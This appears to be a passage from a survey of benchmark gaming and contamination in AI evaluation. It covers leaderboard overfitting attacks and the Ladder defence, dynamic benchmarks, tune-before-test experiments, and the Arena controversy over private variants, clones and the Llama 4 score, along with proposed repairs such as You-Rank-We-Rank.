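To choose the number of tasks per round, Truong and colleagues add the variance of the score to the long-run leakage:

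L(k) = σ²/k + k / (ρ|F| + k).

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of scores across tasks. If ρ|F| is greater than σ², the total is lowest at

k* = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ).

With ρ|F| = 40 and σ = 1, this gives 40 / (6.32 − 1), or about 7.5 tasks.

| Tasks per round | Noise | Leakage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
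| 20 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

A task in this model can be a whole set of questions on one subject, so seven or eight tasks can include many more questions. The optimal number of tasks depends on how much the designer minds noise compared with leakage. The formula omits the factor of 4B from the earlier bound. If B is 1, restoring it lowers the optimum to about 3.4 tasks.

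The guarantee that correction restores alignment allows for some error unless each correction spreads new tasks over everything that matters, instead of filling one narrow gap. Correction can also be slow in practice. Truong and colleagues note that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

### A simulation based on MMLU-Pro

To simulate the game, Truong and colleagues used the answers of 48 models to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They fitted a statistical model that uses eight underlying skills to explain which answers were right. They then built a pool of 400 tasks, of which the simulated designer knew the 90 that required only four of the skills.

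When the designer published its tasks, the developer neglected the other four skills, however many tasks there were. Under random testing, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best possible result. The advantage of random testing grew with the developer's knowledge, as the theory predicts, because a developer that knows no more than the designer can add nothing.

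Over 200 rounds without correction, the loss kept growing, and grew faster when the designer drew more tasks. With correction, it rose at first and then fell. The worst combination was many tasks and slow correction, which Truong and colleagues say describes many benchmarks today.

The formula for k* did less well. With a ρ of 0.01 it gave about 10 tasks, but the best number in the simulation was 3. With a ρ of 0.1 it gave about 12 and the best number was 34, though Truong and colleagues point out that a wide range of choices did almost equally well in this case. Designers can use the formula to see which way to adjust the number of tasks, but probably not to set it.

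The simulation is semi-synthetic because it uses real questions and answers but a simulated developer. Instead of training a language model, this developer divided a fixed budget among eight skills, and the best model was defined as the one that resulted from an equal split. Truong and colleagues also set a question's small demands on a skill to zero, which separated the skills more cleanly than in the original data. If real skills overlap more, training for published tasks will also improve performance on some hidden tasks, and publishing a test will do less harm.

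A hidden test can also widen the gap between scores and user satisfaction if it rewards a slightly different mix of abilities from the public test. This happened on three of the 13 benchmarks in the market that Dave and colleagues simulated. For instance, a clinical benchmark that mainly tested knowledge began to give more credit for reasoning, where the simulated models were stronger, so its scores rose although the models served their users no better. When the private tests kept the same mix as the public ones, no benchmark's gap widened consistently. Dave and colleagues chose the direction of these changes by hand, so the simulation cannot show how often they occur in real hidden tests.

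### Learning a test from its scores

Developers can learn the answers to a hidden test by submitting repeatedly and watching the score. On Kaggle, participants traditionally received the test questions without the answers and could submit many sets of predictions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on a test with yes-or-no answers. A participant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each set kept is slightly better than chance on this test, and the vote combines those small advantages.

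*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) simulates this attack. The participant's score on 1,000 questions rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions, even though the participant had no model and would still have scored about 50% on new questions.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, called the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Suppose the margin is 1 point and a participant's best score is 70%. A submission that scores 70.6% leaves the display at 70%, while one that scores 71.4% raises it to 71% after rounding. Since the display can rise only about 100 times, even thousands of submissions reveal little about the hidden answers.

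For k submissions and n questions, Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most roughly proportional to the cube root of log(k)/n. Under the voting attack, the error of Kaggle's method grows at least in proportion to the square root of k/n. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies this lower bound on Kaggle's error by 10 but raises the upper bound on the Ladder's error by only about 26%.

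They also built a version that sets the margin automatically, requiring an improvement larger than about one standard error. When they used it to rescore 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle contest, the leading ranks barely changed. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the result suggests that the Ladder does not disturb honest competition. They tested its resistance to an attack in a separate simulation with 4,000 answers, where the Ladder's error stayed small while the error of Kaggle's method grew quickly.

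Zheng found that the bound on the error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts a participant controls, and that a participant with a new account for every submission can attack the Ladder as easily as an ordinary leaderboard. Zheng also broke the version that sets its own margin, by starting with equal numbers of yes and no answers and swapping one pair at a time. Hiding scores and showing only exact ranks doesn't help either, because a participant with two accounts can change one answer at a time and watch which account moves ahead, until every answer is right.

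The Ladder also needs many questions. By Zheng's rule of thumb, steps of 10 points require about 1,000 questions and steps of 1 point require a million. A 500-question benchmark would have steps of about 13 points, which is far too coarse to separate the leading AI models.

An AI developer that enters many variants of a model is in much the same position as a participant with many accounts. And the Ladder protects only the answers to particular questions. If a developer trains its model on the test task, the model will do better on new questions of the same type, and the Ladder will correctly show the higher score.

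### Tests that follow models' mistakes

A designer can make old answers less useful by continually adding new questions. In a dynamic benchmark, such as the platform described in *Dynabench* (2021), people look for examples that current models get wrong. Developers use those examples to build better models, and people then search for the new models' mistakes.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, ask whether models keep improving under this process. They assume that in each round developers can build a model with an error rate of at most ε on the current mixture of examples, and that people then find all of its mistakes and add them to the mixture. The final answer to any question is a majority vote among the models from all rounds.

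If developers could fit the data perfectly, three rounds would be enough to make the vote always right, because each model would avoid all its predecessors' mistakes and no two models would be wrong about the same example. With imperfect fitting, three rounds reduce an error of ε to about ε², provided the initial examples are representative enough. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 10% would fall to roughly 1%.

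Shirali and colleagues prove that the error can remain above ε²/8, or 0.125% in this example, however many rounds are added. Each batch makes up a smaller share of the mixture as it grows. Once there are ten equal batches, a model allowed a 10% error can get an entire batch wrong, including examples that earlier models got right. A more complex design combines three sequences of three rounds each and reduces the error to about ε³, or 0.1%. But people have to search for mistakes nine times, and they can't run the sequences in parallel because each one builds on the errors of those before it.

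Wrong answer keys cause a different problem. No model can reliably predict a random label, so people who search for models' mistakes keep finding mislabelled examples. Shirali and colleagues prove that if the share of random labels exceeds ε, these examples can make up a substantial part of the mixture for several rounds.

The limit on progress is a worst case, but Shirali and colleagues also saw improvement stall in simulations. They ran the process 100 times on images from CIFAR-10 and 50 times on sentence pairs from SNLI. They used only examples that an earlier model had classified correctly, so perfect accuracy was possible, but the error still levelled off above zero. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), which used human-written examples, stopped after 20 rounds because performance on its validation sets was also beginning to level off.

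All this happens even though the developers in the theory never game the benchmark. A designer who chooses new tasks only by looking for current models' failures may end up with a test full of oddities and errors. In Truong and colleagues' correction process, the designer instead looks for tasks that people need but the benchmark lacks. Finding them requires information from outside the benchmark, such as incident reports or a review of which languages and kinds of reasoning it covers.

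### Checking a test that nobody can see

If outsiders can't read a test, they can't find errors in its answer key or tell whether the designer has favoured one developer. Truong and colleagues accept that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability.

One solution is to keep the test secret only until scoring ends. In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) propose an occasional contest in which even the types of task remain secret. Developers commit to a fixed version of their model before anyone outside a small committee sees the tasks, and the organisers run every model under the same conditions. The organisers also publish a hash of the sealed test in advance, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered the tasks. After scoring, they release the tasks, the scoring code and the software that ran the test. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) likewise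 recommends publishing hashes in advance and never reusing a task.

Delayed release fits Truong and colleagues' theory well. In their model, the developer already sees each round's tasks after the test, so publishing them does not increase the leakage in the bound. The designer needs a steady supply of new tasks, and still has to correct the pool because developers can learn from published tasks what future ones may look like.

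Nobody has yet run Cruz and Aji's contest. They acknowledge that a handful of tasks may not represent a model's abilities, and that organisers cannot be sure what happens behind a commercial model reached only over the internet. The proposal also depends on the committee to make the test fair, since a hash can prove only that the test did not change.

If a test has to stay secret for longer, outside auditors could check it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) suggests giving access to registered researchers who agree to conditions of use, and releasing other items after an embargo, such as one evaluation cycle. The designer could also publish part of the test and keep the rest secret for later comparisons. A model that did much better on the public part would arouse suspicion, as long as the two parts were equally difficult and covered the same content.

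Even a carefully guarded test may leak when someone uses it, because a designer who tests a commercial model over the internet sends every question to the company that owns it. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by running the test inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. After the company and the designer each verify what software the enclave is running, the company sends in the model, the designer sends in the questions, and the enclave releases only overall results.

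A pilot with the auditing institute AVERI and the industry consortium MLCommons used a secure enclave to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety questions. MLCommons didn't have to show Google its questions or get access to Google's model. The method still requires trust that the cloud provider and the chip makers will not collude, and in this pilot Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. An enclave also can't detect a badly written question or a wrong answer key, so someone independent still has to read the test.

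## Controlled experiments: giving every model the same preparation

Chen and colleagues' argument for tune-before-test assumes that a developer's own preparation gives a model almost no advantage once every model has been tuned the same way. Researchers can test this on open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) introduced tune-before-test and ran the first large experiment in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They proposed it because they doubted that anyone could detect or forbid training on the test task.

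### Why newer models scored higher

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied 56 base models, which have finished pretraining but not post-training. The smallest had 70 million parameters and the largest 70 billion. They divided the models at November 2023, because from about then developers began to report practices such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining. To compare old and new models fairly, they fitted this equation:

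score = r + a × max(0, log C − c) + bN.

Here r is the score from random guessing, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so b is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. That advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model with three passes over the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the estimated advantage of newer models was close to zero on both benchmarks, because older models had improved greatly, often from the level of guessing, while newer ones had gained little. The GSM8K estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 3 points in a related analysis, so newer models may have kept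 a lead of several points on that benchmark.

Newer models could differ from older ones in many ways, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the advantage deliberately by tuning copies of the older models. These copies outscored the untouched originals by slightly more than the newer models had. When the copies and the originals then received the same further tuning, the lead disappeared. This is the most direct evidence that giving every model the same tuning can cancel the advantage from earlier preparation, at least when the two kinds of training are similar.

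Another experiment changed only the format of the questions. On MMLU, a model normally sees four lettered answers and picks a letter. In the alternative "cloze" format, the evaluator checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no detectable advantage over older ones on ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks that normally use the cloze format, but they gained a large one when the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered answers. Switching MMLU to cloze removed their advantage there. Contamination therefore probably doesn't explain most of the MMLU gap. The newer models were better at multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more.

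Keeping a test secret does not solve this problem. Newer models also led on GPQA, a science benchmark whose creators restrict access to the questions, but that lead disappeared once every model received the same tuning. On MMLU-Pro, the same tuning shrank the lead by only 19%. MMLU-Pro questions have ten possible answers, whereas most of the tuning questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four answers per question, the lead remaining after tuning fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant.

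### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models show no sign of it and larger ones suddenly do. Before tuning, the older models did no better than guessing on MMLU until pretraining reached about 10²² arithmetic operations. After tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to beat guessing at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth as much. Scores also rose more steadily. A straight line relating the score to the logarithm of pretraining compute explained 95% of the variation between models, up from 63% before tuning.

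The sudden jump on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a score that takes a model's confidence into account, even though some researchers had blamed such jumps on scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Much of the apparent suddenness seems to have come from small models being unable to handle the format. So if an untuned model scores no better than guessing, a designer can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or just can't express it in the required way.

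### Whether benchmarks agree on the best model

Giving every model the same tuning moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking. To find out whether such changes make rankings more trustworthy, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested whether different benchmarks agree more closely after tune-before-test, which they call train-before-test. They ranked 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks in subjects such as common sense, mathematics and medicine.

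Kendall's τ (tau) measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ rose from 0.52 without tuning to 0.76 with it, which means that two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Including five worked examples in the prompt, which takes much less compute than tuning, raised the average only to 0.61.

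Tuning might have created this agreement by making the models more alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well untuned base models predicted ordinary text written in 2025, after the models' release. This ranking closely matched the benchmark rankings after tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. Tuning therefore seems to reveal existing differences between base models. The match was weaker, at 0.51, for instruction-tuned models, whose post-training tends to make them worse at predicting ordinary text.

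Zhang and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which summarizes differences across many scores using a few underlying factors. A single factor explained 70% of the variation before tuning and 86% afterwards. Models pretrained with more compute generally scored higher on this factor.

### What a common factor can and cannot show

The link with computing power makes the agreement less surprising. Among models whose training details are public, the most heavily trained used over 5,000 times as much pretraining compute as the least. Ranking children aged four to fourteen by height, vocabulary and running speed would also produce three similar lists, because all three traits increase with age. The lists would agree much less if the children were all the same age.

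The same thing happens with language models of similar size.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Average τ without tuning | Average τ with tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Tuning helped in every group, but a τ of 0.28 means that two benchmarks still disagreed on more than a third of model pairs. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because similar models have similar scores. The disagreement matters for leaderboards because developers compete most intensely with rivals whose models are about as capable as their own. The experiment is much better evidence that tuned scores can separate strong models from weak ones than that they can separate first place from second.

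Agreement between rankings is evidence that the benchmarks measure something in common, and the check with ordinary text suggests that this common factor isn't just a side effect of tuning. But researchers can't tell from this agreement whether the factor matters to a hospital or a software company. None of the 24 benchmarks requires a model to write software or complete a long task, and most are multiple-choice. Zhang and colleagues also excluded five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with tuning, so the results apply to tests where tuning works. To establish practical usefulness, researchers would have to compare the rankings with results outside the benchmarks, such as how many errors the tuned models make in a company's work.

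### Running the protocol

An evaluator who followed Zhang and colleagues' procedure would take these steps for each benchmark:

1. Collect at least 1,000 practice examples of the same task and set some aside for validation. The test items must stay separate from both.
2. Fine-tune each model on the practice examples, going through them five times. Repeat this at three learning rates, which control how much each example changes the model.
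3. Choose the version of each model that does best on the validation examples. If tuning did not help, keep the original.
4. Score the chosen versions on the test items and rank them.

The researchers saved computing by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Even so, they needed at least 4,392 training runs to cover 61 models, 24 benchmarks and three learning rates. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who updated every parameter, used about 10,000 hours on H100 chips for tuning and 400 for testing. At an assumed $3 per hour, the tuning would cost about $30,000, or a little over $500 per model. A well-funded leaderboard could afford this, but today's leading systems would cost more to tune because they are far larger than most of these models.

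Zhang and colleagues suggest that evaluators could offset some of the extra computation by running fewer benchmarks, since different benchmarks rank models more similarly after tuning. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tested a small model on GSM8K, and tuning and testing took 32 times as long as testing alone. At that rate, one tuned benchmark would have to replace 32 ordinary ones to keep the total time the same.

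The choice of practice data also affects the result. Wang and Heckel tuned the same mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by more than 16 percentage points. Tuning every model on the same source might therefore still favour a developer whose earlier training suited that source.

Common tuning also can't cancel the effects of preparation that goes beyond the practice data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that selects pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, by default keeping the closest matches, up to 10% of the original text. A model trained this way may have learned facts and skills that other models can't learn from a few thousand practice questions. Some of these may be real improvements, which an evaluator might not want to cancel.

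### Reasoning models

Many benchmarks for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have no practice data. Wang and Heckel developed a version of the protocol that needs only one example with a known answer. The evaluator first uses reinforcement learning on that example to teach the model the format. The model then answers each benchmark question many times, and the evaluator rewards answers that match the most common one. This second stage uses the test questions but not their correct answers. On GSM8K, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as testing alone.

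Wang and Heckel gave the same tuning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, and to several models that other researchers had built by training it further. In published results, the further-trained models led the base model by an average of 27 percentage points. After the shared tuning, the lead almost disappeared. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity with the task.

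That conclusion may be too strong. The tuning is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training that produced several of the models being compared, so the base model may have been catching up in reasoning as well as in familiarity. In one check, models tuned on half of MATH500 did almost as well on the other half, so they had not simply adapted to particular questions. But both halves contain the same kind of mathematics. Testing the tuned models on unrelated reasoning tasks would help separate the two explanations. The experiment does show that a short, inexpensive procedure can reproduce most of the published gains.

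Models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, which were trained on the outputs of a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead even after every model received the same tuning. A developer competing under this protocol would therefore still have a reason to invest in that kind of training.

### Closed models and agents

Outsiders can't download the leading commercial models, and some companies don't make it easy to fine-tune them. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies and argue that a leaderboard using the protocol would give them a reason to allow fine-tuning. That would work only if customers cared enough about the leaderboard for a company to be hurt by its absence from it. Even when companies offer fine-tuning as an online service, the evaluator can't check that each service trains its model equally thoroughly. A company could also design its service to do especially well on the practice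 data that leaderboards use.

Wang and Heckel have not tried their procedure on agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. The procedure also does not extend easily to code, because the most common program among many attempts may be wrong. Practice tasks for agents do exist. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line. It also compares these tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find copied passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. An evaluator would need to run the same kind of check before using such tasks for common tuning.

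The practice tasks also have to teach something useful for the test without demonstrating its exact procedure, which agents could copy. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents learn from experience, has 24 groups of business tasks, each with five for practice and five for testing. It spreads the rules of a business across the practice tasks and combines them differently in the test. Writing such tasks takes much more work than collecting multiple-choice questions. Even with equal tuning, agents would still differ in the tools and instructions their developers supply.

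### Models that people use without preparation

Zhang and colleagues say their protocol measures a model's potential, meaning how well it can perform after adaptation, and they recommend reporting potential alongside the ordinary score. Potential is what matters to a company choosing a model to fine-tune. But most people who use a chatbot never fine-tune it, so they benefit from any preparation the developer has already done.

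Tuning models the same way before testing them can greatly change how they compare. In Wang and Heckel's comparison, a small Llama base model had a published score of 0.6% on MATH500, while a version with further training scored 50%. After common tuning, the scores were about 41% and 46%. A ranking by potential would place the two models close together, even though someone who downloaded the base model and asked it a mathematics question would almost never get a usable answer.

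## Simulation and platform data: rankings built from user votes

On a leaderboard built from user votes, visitors write their own questions and judge models as developers supply them, with no common tuning. A developer can't have a model memorise answers to questions nobody has asked yet. It can still game the ranking by entering several versions of a model until one scores well by chance, or by training a model to write in a style voters like.

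The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, which started in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena and later took the name LMArena. In January 2026, LMArena announced that it had raised $150 million from investors.

### From votes to scores

Simply counting wins would favour a model that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength R and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

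exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)).

Arena estimates the models' strengths by finding the values that make the recorded votes most likely. It reports these on a chess-style rating scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote.

Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B, and B wins 60 of 100 against model C. Each result implies odds of 1.5 to 1, or a lead of about 70 points. A should therefore be 141 points ahead of C and beat it 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. If A then wins only 55 of 100 votes against C, no set of scores fits all three results. The best-fitting scores put each model about 35 points ahead of the next, which predicts that A beats B 55% of the time and beats C 60% of the time.

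The gaps at the top of the real leaderboard are much smaller. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on the rankings, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points in the week to 22 November 2026, and only 2 points between seventh place and tenth.

### Private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models were on the leaderboard.

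"The Leaderboard Illusion" documented the selective reporting that Reiter describes and found that companies tested unreleased variants of their models on Chatbot Arena under anonymous names. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for image questions. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

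To see how much luck could contribute, Cohere entered two identical copies of one model. They scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Cohere also entered two different release candidates of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped. Each interval extended about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap was ordinary noise. This supports the leaderboard's statistics, but a developer allowed to keep the better result would still have gained four places by chance.

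The two sides also disagreed about how much a developer gains by testing many variants. Singh and colleagues simulated this and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the result depended on how widely the researchers assumed the variants' scores varied. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

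A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for the gain from luck alone. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical entries would score about 14 points too high on average. Larger gains require variants that differ in how much voters like them. LMArena considers it good when its votes help a company find its best model, and this is right if voters prefer that model because it is more useful.

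Even 11 points can matter, though. On the November 2026 leaderboard, they would have lifted the model in seventh place to third.

### Unequal access to questions and votes

A company that tests many models also sees more of what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the platform's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of votes, but no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, whoever made them.

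The questions are valuable because visitors repeat them. 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues then trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data, varying only how much of it came from the arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the platform, with GPT-4o judging their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

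| Share of training data from the arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues report that the win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%. LMArena objects that an AI judge scoring 500 fixed questions does not represent human votes on new ones. The experiment is still good evidence that arena data helps with arena-style questions. It is weaker evidence that the data helps with nothing else, because training on conversations is unlikely to raise an MMLU score. Real users' questions from another service would have been a better comparison.

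Removing models from the platform can also distort the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile the mix of questions changed, with Russian prompts, for instance, rising from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model keeps a score based on the old mix, and that score affects the estimates for every model it once faced. In a simulation with four models and two types of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

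### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every result permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. LMArena did not announce a limit. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the system had room for. It promised to state the policy more explicitly and to mark retired models clearly.

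Arena also promised to label some scores as provisional. Before this, a newly released model could appear on the leaderboard with 2,000 votes, all of which might date from the private test that led the company to choose that model. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag in September 2025 for models it had tested anonymously. The tag stays until the model receives enough votes after release.

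Fresh votes correct scores inflated by luck, but only gradually if Arena keeps the old votes. Adding 2,000 fresh votes to 2,000 test votes would halve the average overstatement. Ranking models on fresh votes alone would remove it at once.

In 2025 Arena also changed how it handles votes. It now limits the number of votes it keeps on the most repeated prompts and removes votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. It gives less weight to votes on models that appear very often, which reduces the effect of unequal exposure on the scores. A company that enters many models can still collect more questions.

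### Llama 4

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 exposed a simpler weakness in that the model on the leaderboard could differ from the model people received. In its announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Meta promoted the downloadable model Llama 4 Maverick by citing "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score was just below that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

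LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and said it would tighten its policies. The downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

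Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he explained that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much the 27 private variants contributed to the score of 1417, because Singh and colleagues could not see the variants' scores. Ranking only released versions would have prevented the mismatch between the version that was ranked and the one that was released, but Meta could still have released the chat-optimised version to everyone.

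### How Arena presents its ranking in late 2026

Arena ranks models by score, with no ties, and shows a "rank spread" beside each rank. The spread runs from the best to the worst rank consistent with the scores' confidence intervals. If two rivals' intervals lie entirely above a model's interval and six others overlap it, the model's spread is 3 to 9. Buyers who read the spread will ignore most small leads, but journalists will probably quote the single rank in headlines.

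Some votes now come from people who did not set out to compare two models. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and in May it began to count the resulting votes. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. It estimates both effects and subtracts them from the scores on its main leaderboards.

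### Why an extra copy helps

Even if every result were published, as Singh and colleagues recommend, developers would still have a reason to enter many models. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study a leaderboard on which every entry is public. Each developer wants one of its models to come first, either overall or in a narrower category such as open-weight models. Only its best result matters, so it loses little if its other entries do badly.

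An extra copy of a model, called a clone, gets its own random set of votes. If ten producers each enter one equally good model, each has a 1 in 10 chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, there are 14 equally good entries, and that producer's chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

If all ten producers respond by entering five copies, each is back to a 1 in 10 chance. But if the total number of votes stays the same, each entry gets a fifth as many, so its score is about 2.2 times as noisy. The public gets a worse ranking and no producer gains an advantage, much as when every developer prepares for the same benchmark.

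The votes a clone takes part in also slightly change the estimated scores of all the other models, which can help or hurt its producer. Hays and colleagues prove that the extra chance of winning outweighs this effect if there are enough models and votes and the cloned model has a realistic but uncertain chance of coming first on a list that matters to the producer. The proof assumes that voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so the result does not depend on careless or inconsistent voting.

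Hays and colleagues estimated the size of the advantage by simulating votes, treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. They added one to five clones of one model at a time and recorded the rank of its best copy. Some models gained seven or more places from a single clone.

Cloning produced the largest gains on the lists for coding, expert questions and long conversations, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average. Gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair. Models in crowded parts of the ranking benefited most, and those at the very top and bottom hardly benefited.

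These gains are simulated and don't show that any company has entered clones to raise its rank. Real variants of a model also differ from one another, so a company may have ordinary commercial reasons for entering several.

### You-Rank-We-Rank

Arena could try to detect clones and ban them, but a producer could evade the ban by changing each copy slightly. Hays and colleagues propose a rule that works without knowing which models are clones. They call it You-Rank-We-Rank:

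1. Each producer ranks its own models before it sees their scores.
2. The platform collects votes and calculates Bradley-Terry scores as usual.
3. If a model scores higher than one its producer ranked above it, the platform lowers its score to match.
4. The platform ranks all the models by their corrected scores.

Suppose a producer enters two identical copies, X and Y, and ranks X first. One copy gets 1500 points by luck and the other gets 1480.

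| | Score of X | Score of Y | Best score, ordinary rule | Y after correction | Best score, You-Rank-We-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is lucky | 1500 | 1480 | 1500 | 1480 | 1500 |
| Y is lucky | 1480 | 1500 | 1500 | 1480 | 1480 |

Under the ordinary rule, the producer always gets 1500. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, it gets 1500 half the time and 1480 half the time, an average of 1490, the same as it could expect from entering one copy. The second copy no longer helps because the producer had to pick one copy before the votes came in.

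The same thing happens if a company enters 27 variants that really differ. Its highest corrected score always belongs to the variant it ranked first, so it gains from having many variants only if it can predict which one voters will like best.

Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, a producer can gain at most a negligible amount by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once. This holds for any rankings the producers submit. A small gain remains possible because clones still affect other models' scores. In the simulations of the new rule, cloning gained almost nothing on average, though a few models rose by up to about two places.

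The rule also uses what producers know about their own models. If they rank their models correctly, the largest error in any score cannot increase. In the simulations, the corrected ranking was closer to the true one on all six lists tested, and usually stayed closer when producers made some mistakes. The advantage disappeared only when the producers' rankings were badly wrong.

### Reasons to misreport, and some repairs

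A producer may know which of its models is better and still have a reason to lie. Suppose a company has a closed model with a true strength of 1450 and an open-weight model with a true strength of 1445. Neither can top the overall list, but the open-weight model could top the open-weight list. If the company honestly ranks the closed model first, and that model gets an unlucky score of 1430, the open-weight model can score no more than 1430. Ranking the open-weight model first avoids this risk. It may lower the closed model's score, but that model had no chance of winning.

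One repair is to apply the correction separately within each list, so that a closed model's score doesn't affect the open-weight list. Hays and colleagues prove that honest ranking is then best for a producer that enters each model once, however few votes there are. But two models may appear in one order on one list and in the opposite order on another. The platform also has to define every list in advance, and a customer may have a private list in mind, such as models below a certain price.

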